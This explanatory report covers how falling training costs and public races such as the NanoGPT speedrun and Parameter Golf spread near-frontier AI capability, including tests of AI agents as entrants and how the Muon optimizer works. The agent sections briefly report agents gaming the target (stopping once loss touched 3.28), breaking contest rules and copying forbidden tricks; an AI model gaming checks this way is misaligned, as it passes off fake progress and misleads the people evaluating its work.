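# How public training-efficiency races speed the spread of near-frontier AI capabilities

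## What training efficiency is and how it spreads capability

Training efficiency measures how little computation or money it takes to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model to a fixed level of performance. It has improved quickly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost therefore fell almost fourfold each year. Chip makers, company laboratories and universities all contribute to efficiency gains, as do public contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun, whose entrants race to train a small language model in the least time and publish the winning code.

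A better training method lowers costs for everyone who knows it. When a leading developer shows that an AI model can do something new, such as finding security holes in software, other developers usually follow, partly because training costs are falling. This spread from the first developer to other actors is called diffusion. The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date, and a near-frontier model is at a level that released models reached within roughly the past year. How fast near-frontier capability diffuses determines how long governments and companies have to prepare for it, and affects whether trying to limit it to a few actors is worthwhile.

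### Training a language model and paying for it

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its output depends on its parameters, or weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. At the start of training, the parameters are random and the predictions are useless. The training program feeds in a batch of text, compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that actually came next, calculates which small change to each parameter would have improved the predictions, and makes all those changes at once. It repeats this with new batches, and a large run goes through trillions of tokens.

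Training reduces a model's loss, which is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. At one in twenty, the loss would be 3.0. Developers watch the validation loss, the same average on text the model did not train on, because a model can do well on its training text by memorising it. Validation loss is a convenient finishing line for a race, but it misses part of what makes a modern model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss reflects how well a raw model compresses text and does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants.

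Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in a training run. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest runs have likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, chief architect at Claude developer Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers the disclosure.

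In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) convert FLOP to dollars by dividing the FLOP by what one chip delivers in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly price. Their reference chip, Nvidia's H800, can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. They assume that the main stage of training achieves 15% to 35% of that peak and that a chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At the midpoints of those ranges, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $250 million. Across the full ranges, the cost runs from $120 million to $560 million.

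Staff and AI chips each cost tens of millions of dollars for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). Server components make up another 15–22% of the total, the network between the chips 9–13%, and energy 2–6%. The most expensive training run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, going by the chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*.

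These sums cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that about 10% of it went into final runs. For two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12% and 23%. Most of the rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A follower that can see what worked for the leader should be able to skip much of this exploration. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not because it is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

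### Efficiency and effective compute

One model is more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less training compute. Better algorithms and better training data can both improve efficiency. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, calls both software progress. Researchers often express the result as effective compute, which is actual training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods since a reference date. If methods found since 2024 have halved the compute needed for a given result, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP today has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP relative to 2024. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does far better on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Similar comparisons among OpenAI's models imply that efficiency improves two-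 to fivefold a year.

The overall rate is uncertain, with estimates ranging from about twofold to 60-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two- to sixfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of about three- to fourfold, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure derived from the price of running models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) identifies models that matched an older model's capability with less compute; the median saving was about tenfold a year, with individual cases ranging from twofold to 400-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest overall estimate, which depends partly on subjective weights for different capability levels. Epoch AI's best guess is about tenfold, with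 an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

The estimates vary this widely because there is little data. Developers rarely disclose training compute, and models soon score too close to the maximum on a benchmark for it to track progress for long. Calculating a yearly rate from a single pair of models can give a badly wrong answer. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute, which would annualise to a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million. Threefold and tenfold are reasonable values to use in calculations, but they are assumptions rather than measurements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also finds that some gains are much larger in big training runs than in small ones, so a single yearly rate may overstate what a small developer gets.

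Cheaper chips increase the savings from better software. Computing performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The two gains multiply, so a threefold yearly software gain cuts the cost of a fixed result by a factor of about 4.5 each year.

### The cost of using a model

People often confuse the cost of training a model with the cost of running it, which has its own trend. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004.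 The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at around 75-fold a year, and slows to under fivefold a year two years later. This may be because the first company to reach a score can charge a premium until competitors match it.

Other measures show much slower price declines. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) analyzed 21,024 posted prices across the market and found that prices at constant quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens per task. Zhu's results and Roodman and Bye's can both be true, because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu tracks prices across the whole market. Price declines also have commercial causes. To isolate the technical part, *The Price of Progress* (2025) looks only at open models, to remove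 the effects of competition, and adjusts for cheaper hardware. It finds that prices still fall about threefold a year, according to the passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

So the 13-fold figure can't be used to predict how soon a small developer can train its own model. When a model becomes cheaper to use, more customers can access its capabilities, but they still depend on someone who already has the weights.

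### Routes to a capability

An actor can get a capability that somebody else developed in several ways, including reproduction and distillation. Reproduction means training a model to rebuild a known result from papers, public code and general know-how, without the original weights. It takes compute, data and skilled engineers. Distillation means collecting many of a stronger model's answers and training another model on them to copy the capability.

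An actor can also download a model if its developer has published the weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023. Anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter such an open-weight model. Pilz and colleagues stress that publishing the weights is irreversible, because the developer can no longer enforce rules of use or start charging. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Developers keep more control when they sell access, because the weights stay on their own servers and they can monitor customers, add safeguards or cut someone off. A rival company, a state or a major terrorist group might also break in and copy the weights, which would let it do everything a download allows without the developer's consent.

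Cheaper training helps people reproduce a capability or distill it from an existing model, since both require a training run. It doesn't help someone who downloads, rents or steals a finished model. If a capability becomes available by one of those routes within months, a race that cuts its training cost has little effect on when most people get it.

### The access effect and the performance effect

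Pilz, Heim and Brown, adapting earlier work by Tucker and colleagues on data efficiency, give the standard account of how falling costs affect actors who train their own models. Hardware price performance, f_h, converts an investment of i dollars into a number of operations. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts those operations into performance, p, a hard metric such as loss. Together they give p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions rise over time, so the same i buys a higher p each year.

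An improvement in training efficiency shifts the curve of performance against investment left and up. The leftward shift is the access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less and more actors can afford it. The upward shift is the performance effect, in which a given budget buys more performance, for the leader as well as for everyone else.

Suppose that a capability X appears once performance crosses some threshold, and that three actors are training models: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first, none of them can afford to reach X. As training becomes more efficient, the large investor reaches it first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By the time the company reaches X, the large investor may have reached a further capability, Y. Efficiency gains therefore widen access to X while the large investor keeps its lead.

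Pilz and colleagues make three simplifying assumptions: each actor's investment stays constant, all actors benefit equally from efficiency gains, and actors have only the capabilities of models they train themselves. They acknowledge that none of these holds in practice. Leaders' budgets grow much faster than other actors', which widens the gap between them. Leaders also keep their best methods secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of that for GPT-4 in 2023. A public race adds to this asymmetry, because the leading laboratories can read the winning code, while their own methods get out only through leaks, departing employees or independent rediscovery. Relaxing the last assumption narrows the gap, because actors can download, steal or buy access to models far more capable than any they could afford to train.

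Methods also differ in whether they raise the frontier or mainly widen access. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on about a tenth of the compute of comparable models and matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B. Epoch AI argued at the time that V3's main innovations should also work at the largest scales, and so raise the frontier as well as widen access. Distillation mostly widens access, because the student model learns from a stronger one that already exists. For every race result, it matters whether the method still works in a frontier-sized run or mostly helps people with small budgets.

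Even with equal access to methods, the leader's advantage shrinks when a task has a ceiling on performance. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and being further ahead has mattered very little since. If a dangerous capability works the same way, so that a model is either good enough to do the damage or isn't, followers who reach that threshold have all they need, however far ahead the leader may be.

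Pilz and colleagues conclude from the model that large investors will generally be the first to encounter dangerous capabilities, such as help with bioweapon design or automated hacking, and that these capabilities then spread. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the interval between the first encounter and the spread the critical period. The conclusion seems sound for general-purpose models, but Pilz and colleagues raise two exceptions. Specialised biological tools can be dangerous even when trained with little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A developer can also fail to notice a dangerous capability in its model, and outsiders then find it after release.

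### How long a smaller budget has to wait

The access effect is easy to put into numbers. If a result costs C today and training costs fall r-fold a year, it will cost C/rᵗ after t years. An actor with a budget of b can afford it when C/rᵗ = b, which gives

t = ln(C/b) / ln(r).

Take a result that costs $100 million today, which at the rental prices above is a run of about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The wait in years is then:

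| Yearly fall in training cost | Budget $10 million | Budget $1 million | Budget $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 50-fold | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An actor with $1 million waits 4.2 years if software progress cuts training costs threefold a year, and two years if it cuts them tenfold. Across Epoch AI's 80% interval for software progress, the wait ranges from 1.2 to 6.6 years. This uncertainty of more than five years matters more than a tenfold difference in budget, which changes the wait by little more than three years even at the slowest rate in the table. If chips also get cheaper, the first two figures fall to about 3.1 and 1.7 years. Exploration lengthens the wait because it uses up part of the budget. If only a tenth of the $1 million can go into the final run, as at OpenAI in 2024, the table's $100,000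 column applies.

The leader also benefits from falling costs. By the time the follower can match the leader's original result, costs have fallen by a factor of C/b, here 100, so a leader who still spends $100 million has 100 times the effective compute it began with. This holds for any value of r. Faster progress brings the follower to the old result sooner but does not change the ratio of their effective compute. If the leader's budget grows, the ratio gets worse for the follower. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, which would give the leader a further factor of 12 over two years. Over 4.2 years, the factor would be about 190 and the run would cost $19 billion, so such growth has to slow at some point.

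By the same formula, a new method that makes a one-time k-fold cut in the cost of training shortens the wait by ln(k)/ln(r) years, whatever the follower's budget. Halving the cost shortens it by 7.6 months if costs are otherwise falling threefold a year, and by 3.6 months if they are falling tenfold. These figures are upper limits for a race result of that size, which contributes less if the method saves less in larger runs or if the follower would soon have learned of it elsewhere.

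## How public training races work and what they have found

In 2017, researchers at Stanford University launched DAWNBench, a contest to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy in the least time or for the least money. Most earlier machine-learning contests had rewarded the highest accuracy, however much computing it took. Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, later worked on training speed records for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In 2024 he started a similar race for language models, the NanoGPT speedrun.

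The race began with llm.c, a program by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy that retrains the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. In May 2024, llm.c took 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips to reach a validation loss of 3.28, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about one in 27. On 28 October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported reaching the same loss in 6.7 seconds, about 400 times as fast.

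### From an idea to a record

The race had three rules in November 2024, according to the copy in BlinkDL's *RWKV-7*, part of an offshoot of the project. Entrants could not change the training or validation text, which came from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, but they could choose how much of it the program processed at a time. The model could use at most 124 million parameters for each token. It had to reach a validation loss of 3.28 or lower. Entrants could change everything else, including the model's architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that turns prediction errors into parameter changes) and the low-level code that runs on the chips.

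An entrant changes the script behind the current record and submits the new version to the project's public code repository, along with logs of its runs. A maintainer then checks the gain, which is the time saved on one machine, because the same script runs at slightly different speeds on different machines. In an example from METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, the record was 86.10 seconds, but the record script took 86.74 seconds on the entrant's machine. The entrant's version took 86.22 seconds on the same machine, saving 0.52 seconds, so the official record became 85.58 seconds. The winning script is public, and the next entrant starts from it.

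Three Yale students set a record this way in May 2026 as part of a class, and one of them describes the work in *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026). They tried a couple of dozen ideas. They tested each with a single training run, which was enough to eliminate about a third of them. They tested the rest with eight runs each, because the loss varies by about 0.0014 from run to run and a smaller improvement could easily be luck.

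The idea that worked was Exclusive Self-Attention, a method from a published paper that had also done well in another race, OpenAI's Parameter Golf. In a language model's attention layers, each token gathers information from the tokens before it. Part of a layer's output only repeats information about the token itself, which the model already carries forward by another path. Exclusive Self-Attention subtracts that part. The students first subtracted all of it in three layers, and every run ended with a loss just above 3.28. They then let each attention head, a separately trained part of a layer, learn how much to subtract, and extended the method to six layers. This added 36 parameters and lowered the loss to about 3.275.

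The race is decided by training time, so the students used the lower loss to shorten the run, cutting it from 1,440 steps to 1,410. Over ten runs, the average loss was 3.27865, still under the limit, and training time on their machine fell from 80.40 to 79.85 seconds. Without the new method, the same cut left the loss at 3.283, above the limit. The official record dropped by 0.6 seconds to 81.2 seconds. Most recent records are improvements of about this size, made through small changes to a script that many people have already tuned, and each one makes the next record a little harder to set.

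### Where the speedup came from

In April 2026, METR classified the race's first 77 records by where each record's main idea came from. Thirty-six contributors set these records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imported: applied directly from a paper or software library | 6.7× | Flash Attention 3, a library that computes attention faster |
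| Adapted: existing work with significant changes | 3.0× | Skip connections borrowed from image models |
| Invented: the core idea originated in the race | 1.6× | Paired Head Attention, a new attention mechanism |

These factors multiply to about 32, which matches the total apart from rounding. On a logarithmic scale, imported ideas account for 55% of the speedup, adapted ideas for 32% and invented ones for 14%. One invention, the Muon optimizer, cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes in October 2024, a speedup factor of 1.26. All the other inventions together contributed only about as much as Muon did.

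Many of the gains required little originality. Switching to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for computing attention, made training 30% faster. Installing a newer version of PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks, cut training time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes. METR attributes about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup to ideas of shallow or moderate depth.

The categories are partly a matter of judgement. One METR researcher assigned them with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and adapting an idea is hard to separate from inventing one. Even Muon relies on a mathematical step that Jordan adopted after reading the draft of a theoretical paper. Still, imported ideas lead by so much that they would remain ahead if a few records changed category. Up to March 2026, the entrants mostly gathered ideas that other people had published, tested them under the same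 conditions and combined the ones that worked into a single recipe.

That is useful to anyone who wants to train a model cheaply, because the literature contains many proposed improvements and a reader can't tell which of them still help once the others are in place. The race has shown which ones do for one small model, and the result is a working script.

It has also been cheap to produce. METR later estimated that the first 82 records took about 1,650 hours of human work, or $250,000 at $150 an hour. METR based the estimate on an AI model's reading of the code changes, scaled up to match what two contributors remembered about six records. The statistical uncertainty in that scaling alone gives a range of roughly 1,100 to 2,700 hours. Chips cost each of the two contributors only $3,000 to $4,000 across all their records. Importing an idea took about two hours of work for each 1% of speedup,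 and inventing one took about eight times as long. The figure for imported ideas leaves out the work of the researchers who first had them.

The list of records also leaves out failures. Both contributors told METR that most of their time went into ideas that didn't work, and one spent about 20 hours looking for a hypothesis that led to a 0.7% gain. This survivorship bias can mislead anyone who uses the list to judge how hard research is or how often new ideas work. A follower who copies the winning script doesn't have to repeat those failures, which is one reason publishing it could speed diffusion.

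How much time this saves a follower depends on what it would have known anyway. If the whole 31-fold gain were new to it, the follower would save 3.1 years by the formula in the previous section, assuming costs otherwise fall threefold a year. But a competent laboratory reads the same papers as the entrants. If only the 1.6-fold gain from methods the entrants invented is new to it, it saves five months, or two and a half months if costs are falling tenfold a year. Most followers probably fall between these extremes, because they may know about a paper without having tested its method. A capable laboratory should be near the lower extreme. All these figures assume that the methods work equally well in large training runs.

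The share of records that came from new ideas has grown, from one of the first 20 to a third of the later ones. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a 2025 post by one of the leading contributors, covers a period when the record fell from about three minutes to two minutes and 20 seconds. According to the post, many of the methods had not appeared anywhere outside the race's own code.

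One reader of the post objected that sharing such methods advances AI capabilities, so a better post does more harm. The contributor replied that leading laboratories were probably far ahead, and likened the worry to asking whether a school chemistry class encourages nuclear weapons. The contributor had studied language models for only six months, in free time from an unrelated job, so it is plausible that well-staffed laboratories had already found the same things, but the contributor had no inside knowledge of them. The contributor also didn't address smaller developers, who stand to gain from publication because they don't have the leaders' private methods.

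### How fast the race has moved

A 31-fold speedup over the 22 months from May 2024 to March 2026 is about 6.5-fold a year (31^(12/22)). METR cites two analyses, by Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach, which estimate that compute efficiency rose only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. Both analyses count from 2019, when OpenAI trained the original GPT-2. Spread over those seven years, a 31-fold gain is also about 1.6-fold a year (31^(1/7)).

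The two rates differ because llm.c was out of date on the day the race began. It was essentially a copy of GPT-2 with better training text and with code suited to modern chips. It lacked several improvements to the architecture that researchers had published since 2019, such as rotary embeddings, a better way to tell the model where each token stands in the text. When the entrants added them, they collected about five years of other people's progress in a few months. A breakdown of the record by period makes this visible:

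| Period | Record | Speedup | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 minutes to 3 minutes | 15× | 58× |
| January 2025 to March 2026 | 3 minutes to 86 seconds | 2.1× | 1.9× |
| March to October 2026 | 86 seconds to 39.9 seconds | 2.2× | 3.7× |
| 28 October 2026 | 39.9 seconds to 6.7 seconds | 6.0× | one entry |

Once the entrants had caught up with the literature, their pace fell to 1.9-fold a year, near the long-run estimate. The 6.5-fold rate therefore mostly reflects how quickly volunteers can combine known methods when starting from an old script. It would be a mistake to project that rate forward or treat it as the speed of scientific progress.

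Progress then picked up in 2026, and the latest record, set by Brunborg's script, was a sixfold gain. The script gives the model hints retrieved using n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens. Counting from May 2024, this entry raises the race's average rate from 5.7-fold to 12-fold a year. It could also change METR's finding that inventions contributed the least, since all earlier inventions together gave only a 1.6-fold gain. However, n-grams and retrieval are both old ideas in language modelling, so METR's scheme might count the method as an adaptation. The hints spare a very small model from learning which tokens tend to follow each other, but the gain may be smaller for larger models, which learn those patterns early in training anyway.

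Karpathy has measured the long-run trend in dollars, in figures quoted by Willison (2026). His nanochat project trains a model to match the full-size GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score over 22 tests. OpenAI's training run in 2019 used 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week and cost about $43,000, at $8 per chip-hour. By January 2026, nanochat could beat GPT-2's score after three hours on eight H100s, for about $73. Karpathy calculates that the cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, and notes that many of nanochat's latest improvements came from the NanoGPT speedrun.

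The 2.5-fold rate partly reflects cheaper chips. If computing performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year over the whole period, as Epoch AI estimates for the years since 2023, better methods and data account for the remaining 1.7-fold. That is close to Whitfill and Gundlach's figure, although Karpathy used a different target and a larger model.

All these long-run rates are lower than the threefold to tenfold a year that is a reasonable estimate for AI models in general. Part of the gap comes from the speedrun's rules. Entrants can't change the training text, so the race misses gains from better data, and it leaves out reinforcement learning. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that some methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones, which may also explain some of the gap. The speedrun therefore measures only part of software progress cleanly.

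### Races with other limits

OpenAI's Parameter Golf gave every entrant the same training time, ten minutes on eight H100s, and the lowest validation loss won. The model's weights and training code together had to fit into 16 megabytes, whereas the speedrun's 124 million parameters take up about 250 megabytes at the usual 16 bits each. Entrants therefore worked hard on storing each weight with fewer bits (quantization) and on reusing the same layers several times.

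OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants in eight weeks. The speedrun had attracted 38 contributors in its first two years. A sponsor's $1 million in free computing helped, and so did AI programming agents, which the vast majority of participants used. OpenAI's starting script scored 1.22 bits per byte, a measure of loss that doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens. The best entry in a side contest for unusual designs reached 1.12, an 8% improvement. These scores don't convert directly into training cost savings, so Parameter Golf is harder to compare with a speedrun.

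Methods spread quickly within Parameter Golf and between the races. Many submissions were small changes to the current leader's code. When an entry broke the rules and got an unusually good score, other participants' agents sometimes copied the forbidden trick and built on it. Hundreds of submissions arrived on the busiest days, and OpenAI built an AI system to flag suspicious ones for human reviewers. OpenAI credits one participant with introducing a component that blends each token's representation with that of the previous token, but speedrun entrants had added a very similar one in 2025.

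Entrants in NanoGPT Slowrun instead get a small, fixed amount of text and try to reach the lowest validation loss. Some tracks limit computation tightly, while others barely limit it. A winning method may use far more computation to learn more from the same text. That would help a developer who is short of text, but it wouldn't make training affordable for one who is short of chips, so Slowrun has the weakest connection to the access effect.

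Another race is for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical or financial records. Entrants use a single, cheaper Nvidia chip, the L40S, and must beat a random forest, an older statistical method that is still competitive on this kind of data. The clock covers only training, not the generation of artificial training tables. An entrant could therefore gain by moving work into that stage, in which case the total cost would fall proportionally less than the recorded time.

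In new races, records fall quickly at first, as they did in the speedrun's first months. vineeth98 set up a race in LoRA fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model by training a small set of added parameters. Entrants use one chip to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to solve 57% of a set of school mathematics problems. Within three days, the record fell almost sevenfold, from 11 minutes and 57 seconds to one minute and 44 seconds. The winner discarded the less useful training examples and computed the loss in a way that needs less memory. The organiser had provided a plain starting script, and both kinds of improvement were already familiar, so the early drop again reflects the starting point more than new discoveries.

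### Fitting the target too closely

A race with a fixed target rewards any change that reaches it sooner, whether or not the change would help elsewhere. Some gains depend on the hardware. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that training sped up noticeably when the script had 56 or 72 of one kind of single-number parameter instead of 64, probably because of how eight chips divide these parameters among themselves and read them from memory. On a different machine, the effect could disappear or reverse.

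Other gains depend on the exact target loss. djdumpling found that the last 200 steps of training largely determine whether a run gets below a validation loss of 3.28, and that earlier entrants had tuned those steps by hand. Any new schedule had to compete without the benefit of that tuning, and all the students' attempts failed.

Good methods can also lose the race. Several optimizers the students tried keep long-running averages, which need more than the race's roughly 1,500 steps to become useful. They lost, but might do well in a normal training run, which is much longer. Anyone who treats the winning script as a complete guide to efficient training would miss them.

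Repeated runs protect against luck within one entry, but they don't prevent over-fitting to the validation text. Thousands of experiments have now used the same text, and entrants keep the changes that happen to do well on it, so some of the measured gain is probably specific to that text. It is unclear how much, although the largest early gains came from methods that had already worked in other projects, where over-fitting to FineWeb can't explain their success.

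### AI agents as entrants

The speedrun's official history credits each of four records from late 2025 to early 2026 jointly to an AI agent and a human. METR rates all four as shallow or moderate, like most human entries from the same months. Station, one of the agents, found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a mistake that people had overlooked for months. Nobody outside the teams knows how many failed attempts preceded these records or how much help the agents had.

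Controlled tests are more informative. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turned the early records into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent gets the previous record's script, sometimes with a hint about the next improvement, and has to match the next record's speedup. Agents at the time recovered less than half of the speedup human entrants had achieved, even though the solutions were already public.

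A year later, agents were setting records. Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, let Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 work for about two weeks on a track of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. Entrants on this track can change only the optimizer and a few related settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the agents used about 14,000 chip-hours on about 10,000 training runs. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human entry's 2,990.

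The agents depended heavily on human work, however. They could read other entrants' public submissions, and a central part of Opus's winning script came from one of them. Opus found that submission only after Opus had stopped working and the staff had restarted it. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The staff stepped in about 100 times over the whole experiment, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or got stuck on one method.

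In July 2026, METR tested six models as agents on the main, timed track, giving each up to $10,000 and five days. In earlier trials that started from a record set in November 2024, Opus 4.7 had proposed what it called known speedrun improvements, which it must have picked up from its training data. To avoid this contamination, METR moved the starting point to March 2026 and found no sign that the models knew the later records.

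From there, Claude Opus 4.8 made training only about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, as much as one or two typical human entries. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their scripts. Agents also tried to exploit the target, for example by stopping as soon as the loss touched 3.28. The race's maintainer judged about 70% of the better agents' ideas acceptable, though mostly "fiddling with knobs".

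METR also estimates the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement, assuming that each 1% gain costs $2,500 in human work. This break-even budget was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Agents were better value than people only on smaller budgets. These estimates are rough and depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people could find a 1% gain for $1,000, the break-even budget for Opus 4.8 would drop to $120. Chips made up 70% to 90% of the agents' costs, largely because METR's setup kept 32 of them available at all times, and a more careful setup would cost less.

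In August, Prime Intellect ran 18 models on the step-counting track without internet access, for a total of 153 runs. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* gives the starting point as 3,290 steps and the human record as 2,600. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, and most of the others closed less than 40%. The models mostly found the same ideas, but the better ones tested them more carefully, repeating experiments with borderline results and returning to rejected ideas after the rest of the script had changed. None found a fundamentally new method.

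GPT-5.5's results show how much access to other people's entries may matter. The model got down to 2,950 steps in May, when it could read them, but only to 3,234 in August without that access. Its August run lasted little more than a day, though, so losing access probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Fable 5's result weakens the case that races are essential for spreading capabilities. Its best run took 8.7 days on eight chips, or about 1,700 chip-hours, which would cost about $5,000 at $3 per chip-hour, plus the fees for using Fable 5. The agent recovered most of what the human entrants had achieved on this track, without seeing their scripts. The models were trained on the research literature, and most of the speedrun's gains also came from recombining ideas from that literature. A small developer who can rent such an agent could assemble much of an efficient recipe without a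 race, at least for a model this small, where each experiment takes minutes.

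## Whether race results carry over to large models

A speedrun entry trains a model of 124 million parameters with very roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the largest training runs have likely passed 10²⁶. A method that halves the compute needed for the small model might save the same share for a large one, a larger share, or nothing. If it saves nothing, the race has little effect on how soon other developers reach near-frontier capability. Muon, the optimizer that came out of the speedrun in October 2024, is the clearest case because several companies have since trained very large models with it and several research groups have tried to measure its advantage.

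### How Muon works

Most of a language model's parameters are entries in matrices, or rectangular tables of numbers. At each training step, the program computes a gradient for every matrix, which shows how a small change to each entry would affect the loss. The optimizer uses these gradients to adjust the parameters and reduce the loss. AdamW, long the standard optimizer, treats each parameter separately. It keeps running averages of the parameter's gradient and of the gradient's square, then divides the first by the square root of the second so that parameters with small gradients still move.

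AdamW therefore ignores how the entries of a matrix work together, as Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, a study from the chip maker Nvidia, point out. Muon treats the matrix as a whole. Its first step is momentum, a running average that smooths out the noise between batches:

Mₜ = βMₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)Gₜ

Here Gₜ is the current gradient, and β is a number such as 0.9 that sets how slowly the average changes.

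The second step makes M nearly orthogonal. M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold perpendicular directions and Σ holds their strengths, called singular values. A few strong directions tend to dominate the gradient, so an ordinary step mostly follows those. Muon replaces M with UVᵀ, which gives every direction a strength of 1, so the weaker directions count as much as the strong ones.

Computing U and V exactly is slow. Muon instead uses a Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication, the operation AI chips do best. It divides M by its overall size to get a matrix X, then repeats this update, usually five times:

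X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

The update leaves U and V unchanged and replaces each singular value σ with aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵. *Muon* (2025), a paper that tests the optimizer at several model sizes, gives the usual coefficients as a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Over five rounds with these coefficients, a singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. One of 0.01 ends at 0.70, so two directions that differed tenfold in strength become almost equal. Neither value is exactly 1, but training still works despite the error.

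Muon updates only the matrices in the hidden layers. AdamW updates everything else, including the table that converts tokens into numbers, according to *MeqMuon* (2026), which proposes a variant of Muon. Muon needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average per parameter instead of two. In December 2024, the project claimed on its GitHub page that Muon made training over 30% more data-efficient and added less than 3% to training time.

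### From a speedrun record to trillion-parameter models

Muon produced the speedrun's third record, a 1.26-fold speedup. The PyTorch project credits it with a somewhat larger gain in the speedrun, 35% faster training, and with a gain of about 25% at 1.5 billion parameters.

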